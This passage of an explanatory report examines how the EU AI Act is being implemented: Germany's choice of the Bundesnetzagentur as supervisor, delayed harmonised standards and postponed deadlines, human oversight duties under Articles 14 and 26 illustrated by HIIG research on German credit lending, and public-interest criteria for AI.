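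The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, which creates a conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars have criticised the Act for this. Several rules reduce the conflict. The adopted Act (European Union, 2024) forbids notifying authorities from selling consultancy or competing with the bodies they approve. Notified bodies must also inform one another of refusals. Hofmann describes this exchange as a way to make decisions uniform, but it also makes it harder for a rejected provider to find a more lenient assessor.

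The omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for the outside assessment of a small group of systems, those that require one and are supervised by the AI Office. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body and can take the task away at once if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer hires it, so a strict assessor has less reason to fear losing a customer. These rules would cover, for example, an emotion-recognition system that a model developer builds on its own model.

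### Germany's choice of supervisor

In November 2023 Hofmann could say little about Germany's plans for implementing the law. In reply to a parliamentary question, the federal government had said on 2 September 2022 that it could implement the law only once the final version was available. The government planned no significant role for the states or municipalities. The CDU/CSU parliamentary group, then in opposition, seemed to expect a special role for the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. Hofmann thought the agency could take the lead because of its expertise in digital matters.

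This turned out to be right, but the decision took a long time. Member states were supposed to have their authorities in place by 2 August 2025. Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists the government's bill on the Bundestag's agenda for 11 June 2026. ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported the next day that parliament had passed it. The law, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). That was almost a year after the deadline and four days before the Act's general date of application.

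KI-MIG settles which authorities are responsible, how Germany supports innovation and how it fines offenders. The Bundesnetzagentur is now the central contact point and supervisor. Its main powers come from the AI Act itself. It can demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data, order corrections, and take a dangerous system off the market. Hofmann wrote that authorities could request source code if they had reasonable grounds. The adopted text allows this only if the code is necessary for the assessment and other checks have already failed.

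The agency would be the first public body able to examine the warehouse program, and would normally do so only after employers had begun using it. Much therefore depends on how many systems the agency inspects.

The agency shares its task with financial supervisors, who normally oversee the high-risk systems of banks and insurers. The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the maker of the warehouse program had built it on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the maker, while the Bundesnetzagentur would still supervise the warehouse operator. The Bundesnetzagentur could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would.

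Not everyone wanted the Bundesnetzagentur in this role. Germany's data protection authorities had proposed in May 2024 that they should supervise the Act themselves, since they already protect people's rights in automated data processing. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the single supervisor in *KI-MIG* but urged the state to build up effective supervision quickly. Its members have a commercial interest in this because they can earn money as notified bodies, but the request is still reasonable, since no German company can become a notified body until a working authority can approve it.

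### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

The standards have taken even longer than the German law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. The organisations missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it can help the warehouse company organise its work but does not specify how accurate the scores must be. The other standards are still in development.

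The EU responded by postponing the high-risk duties through an omnibus. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The changes have applied since 27 July.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
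| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For now, testing companies already approved under product law may, under certain conditions, assess AI in products covered by that law. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The delay's effects can outlast the new dates, because the duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. If the warehouse company launches its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment. Software rarely stays the same for long, but companies still have an incentive to launch early and change little. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

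Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Hofmann worried about weak checks. Both criticisms can be correct, since a company may have to produce extensive paperwork that no independent person reads.

The postponement supports Hofmann's view that the Act would depend on its standards. The European Union justifies the postponement by citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Germany was among the countries that were slow to create theirs. The new dates apply even if the remaining standards are late again. In that case, providers would have to prove compliance by their own technical means, which Hofmann described as more complex, more expensive and less legally secure.

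## Human oversight and the public interest

High-risk systems undergo a conformity assessment before they go on sale. Once they are in use, the AI Act relies on people to notice their mistakes. In July 2024, Philipp Mahlow, Theresa Züger and Lara Kauter asked under what conditions people can do this, and HIIG's later study of German lenders partly answers that question. Züger's work on public interest AI starts from the concern that even a well-supervised system may still benefit only its owner.

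### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the article in full. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

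- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

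Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank buys an AI system for credit scoring, the software company must make the scores understandable and reversible, and the bank must assign someone able to reverse them. Neither duty requires a person to review every decision. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, neither applies yet.

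### A wider loop

In *AI under supervision*, an HIIG blog post of 17 July 2024, Mahlow, Züger and Kauter count both people who improve an AI system and people who monitor it as humans in the loop. This definition covers a doctor who uses AI for a first assessment of X-rays and the workers who cleaned the system's training data, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns only people in the doctor's position.

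The wider definition makes sense because a supervisor at the end of the process may not see a bias that entered with the data. But it also makes it harder to say who should have stopped a wrong decision. The project's later publications limit the term to people with a significant influence on the quality of decisions.

The post names three obstacles to good supervision. People trust machines too much, they often cannot see how a system reached its result, and training data can carry past human prejudice into new decisions. Opacity also makes it hard for the people affected to prove discrimination.

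Mahlow, Züger and Kauter illustrate the danger with two scandals, only one of which involved AI. In the British Post Office case, the accounting program Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people. Horizon was conventional software, so the AI Act would not have covered it. Investigators, prosecutors and judges all reviewed the cases, but they believed the program's figures over the accused. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because the Post Office also failed to disclose known problems with Horizon to the defendants.

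In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents for repayment. It used a self-learning AI model to score applications for risk, and foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show why it had selected a family. Article 14 addresses this weakness, though it would not have prevented the whole scandal. Other fraud investigations targeted many families without using the model, and the demands to repay a full year's benefits over small errors came from officials.

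### Inside the German credit decision

The post introduced the research project Human in the Loop?, which Wolfgang Schulz leads and the Stiftung Mercator is funding from October 2023 to September 2027. The project plans four case studies, according to HIIG's *Human in the Loop?*. The first dealt with consumer credit and the second with content moderation, where software filters posts on social networks and people often make the final decision. The content moderation team published a code of conduct in 2025 and presented it that November to a working group of the EU board that coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act. A third study, on aviation, began in March 2025.

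*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the people, software and data flows behind a loan of up to about €1 million. Banks do not like to reveal how they decide on loans, since competitors could copy their criteria and applicants could exploit weaknesses, so the researchers depended on people who were willing to talk. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, of whom ten worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers and representatives of the financial supervisor BaFin and of Schufa, the main German credit bureau.

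The bank's software combines its own data on the customer with an external credit score and shows a traffic light. Green means staff should approve the loan, red means they should reject it, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. The analyst typically decides only one or two cases a day and can depart from the software's rating. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) found in *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* that front-desk staff have in effect no discretion when the light is clearly green or red. They can, however, flag an unusual case for a manual decision.

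One adviser interviewed told of a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. He had enough money to bridge the gap, but the software classified him as having no income. Human judgement, however, can add a prejudice that the software does not have. The same adviser described colleagues who turned down a business because another firm in its sector had once defaulted.

Many people in the process did not understand the software, which is the study's most awkward finding for Article 14. Front-desk staff called it AI, but managers explained that it follows fixed rules. Nobody the researchers spoke to had a full view of the process. Züger and colleagues recommend that banks appoint someone to oversee the whole process, and that software be able to bring in a person when its output is uncertain.

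The interviews show only what bank employees believe about their work, and the belief that "people make the decisions" flatters them. The team did not measure how often staff overrule the software or whether the results improve when they do. Like Robodebt, the systems in the study may also be too simple to count as AI under the Act. The findings are more useful as a warning about the AI that some interviewees expect to replace these programs.

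### Good for the bank

Mahlow, Züger and Kauter asked whether a good credit decision is one that benefits the applicant, the bank or society. A simplified calculation shows how far their interests can diverge.

Suppose a bank earns €800 on a loan if the customer repays it and loses €5,000 if the customer defaults. It breaks even when about 14 percent of customers default. If the bank assumes a rate of 15 percent for applicants on parental leave, it expects to lose €70 per loan and rejects them all. Lenders define a good decision as profitable, low in defaults and lawful, and the rejections meet at least the first two conditions. But even at that rate, 85 of every 100 rejected applicants would have repaid. If most of them are mothers, the rule also deepens an existing inequality. The bank would also count a loan as a success if the customer repaid it only by going without heating, even though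 the loan was bad for the customer.

The bank's assumption may also be wrong. At a true default rate of 10 percent, it would earn €220 per loan. The bank cannot learn this from its own records, because they show defaults only on loans it granted. Züger and colleagues point out this limitation in their practice report.

The researchers praise the traffic light's yellow signal as a model for other fields, but it responds to uncertainty about default, not to possible discrimination. If the software wrongly predicts with high certainty that parents on leave will default, it shows red. The application then stays with front-desk staff, who have little discretion, and the analyst with the time and authority to question the rule normally never sees it. An overseer under Article 14 would have to look for risks to fundamental rights, which is a different task from predicting defaults.

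For this reason, HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) recommends measures beyond supervision. It proposes extending Germany's General Equal Treatment Act to consumer credit and shifting the burden of proof, so that rejected applicants could challenge a bank more easily. It also calls for clearer explanations to customers, better staff training and a human contact for unusual cases.

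### Can anyone prove that oversight works?

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticize the Act's approach to automation bias in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Both have links to HIIG. Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, is a former associated researcher at the AI & Society Lab, and Ruschemeier has co-authored work with Jascha Bareis.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although many of its causes lie with the deployer. A provider can design a clear screen and write a warning, but it cannot reduce an employee's workload or make sure that contradicting the system does not damage the employee's career. They argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also tackle the causes they control. This reading is plausible, but it is not stated in the Act.

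The duty itself is also weak. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a company might think that a line in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing should not count. But a breach would be difficult to prove, because a single mistake could have causes other than too much trust in the machine. Courts would probably need experts to examine the working conditions and records, such as how many seconds an employee spent on each case.

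Sometimes the right decision is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from earlier work in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which fails the fairness test if the provider has set a minimum of 80 percent. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on one fixed percentage. An overseer who accepts the list is therefore not necessarily showing automation bias.

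Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing oversight. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer can pass every item and still approve whatever the machine suggests. The auditor could instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct errors. This gives real evidence, but it needs specialists, costs a lot and may have to be repeated when the software or the staff change. The researchers suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. Their position paper does not test either method.

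Such an experiment would have to count both the wrong recommendations that people accept and the correct ones they overturn. Suppose a system makes recommendations on 200 loan applications and gets 20 wrong. An analyst who catches 18 of the mistakes seems almost immune to automation bias. But if the analyst also overturns 60 correct recommendations, the bank ends up with 62 wrong decisions instead of 20. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act could encourage this kind of overcorrection because it mentions only the bias towards trusting machines.

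The case for human oversight is therefore strongest for unusual situations that the software cannot represent, and much weaker as a general guarantee of fairness. Human oversight also does not exempt a bank from data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score would probably still count as one if a bank employee only passed on a red light, even if the bank met all the oversight duties in the AI Act.

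### Whose good counts

The 2022 article *AI for the public*, by Züger and HIIG researcher Hadi Asghari, approached AI from the theory of the public interest. On this view, nobody can define the public interest in advance for all cases, so a community has to work it out for each problem through a fair procedure in which those affected take part. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) restates the five criteria for AI that follow from this. The Act meets them to very different degrees.

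| Criterion | What it demands | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public justification | Explain publicly why AI serves a public interest here and why it beats the alternatives | Leaves it out |
| Equity | Avoid discrimination and promote equality | Requires checks for bias in the data of high-risk systems, but no contribution to equality |
| Deliberation and participatory design | Let affected people influence design and governance | Encourages it through voluntary codes of conduct |
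| Technical safeguards | Ensure data quality, accuracy, privacy and security | Requires most of this for high-risk systems and leaves privacy mainly to the GDPR |
| Openness for validation | Let third parties check whether the system does what it should | Gives authorities access, but not the public |

Public authorities come closest to having to justify their use of AI publicly. Most of them must register their use of high-risk systems and publish a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. But the assessment deals with possible harm, and an authority does not have to show that it needed AI. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but this duty does not give workers a say.

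Because of these gaps, a company cannot cite compliance with the Act as proof that its system serves the public. The gaps do not make the Act a failure, since a product safety law sets minimum conditions for all products and cannot require each one to benefit society.

Züger and Asghari returned to the subject as editors of a special issue of the journal Internet Policy Review. In *AI systems for the public interest* (2024), they complain that talk of "AI for good" rarely goes beyond references to ethics and leaves open what the phrase means for developing a system. The issue includes interviews on AI's environmental impact and on the tension between public interest and profit.

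Züger (2024), *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker*, is the interview that deals most directly with the AI Act. According to its introduction, the two professors consider the Act a step in the right direction but think "public interest AI" could become a mere marketing label. Klinger, a political scientist, calls the Act's approach promising because it makes companies consider the harm their products may cause. She sees little reason to believe companies that advertise their AI as good, since they have hardly any incentive to build it for the public. Ideally, she says, the public would fund and control open-source systems.

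Hacker, a legal scholar, warns of "ethics washing" and would have liked stricter rules for foundation models and facial recognition. He and others campaigned unsuccessfully for researchers' right to examine powerful models, similar to the access to platform data under the Digital Services Act. He also thinks liability for damage might have achieved much the same as the Act. The EU has since extended its product liability rules to software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026.

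Both want more than regulation. Hacker contrasts a German technology and climate fund of €1 billion up to 2030 with the 37 billion that Meta planned to spend on AI in 2024 alone. He also complains that medical researchers struggle to get permission to use health data, while social media companies collect personal data almost for free.

Züger's current project, Impact AI, tries to test claims about "AI for good" one by one. It runs from 2025 to 2029, funded by the VolkswagenStiftung, with Greenpeace Germany and Economy for the Common Good as partners. For each AI project, its auditors examine documents and conduct at least four interviews with managers and technical staff, using a guide of 218 questions. They ask why the project uses AI, who took part in its design and how much energy it consumes. Where necessary, they also speak to users and people affected. Züger and colleagues stress that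 the method does not check legal compliance or award a label.

The first assessment, published in 2026, covers Full Fact AI, a British program that searches the media for claims worth checking and leaves people to judge whether they are true. The report describes the program's strengths and recommends improvements, according to HIIG's *Impact AI*. The team plans 15 case studies in total. Participation is voluntary, so the method will mostly reach organisations already willing to open their systems to criticism.
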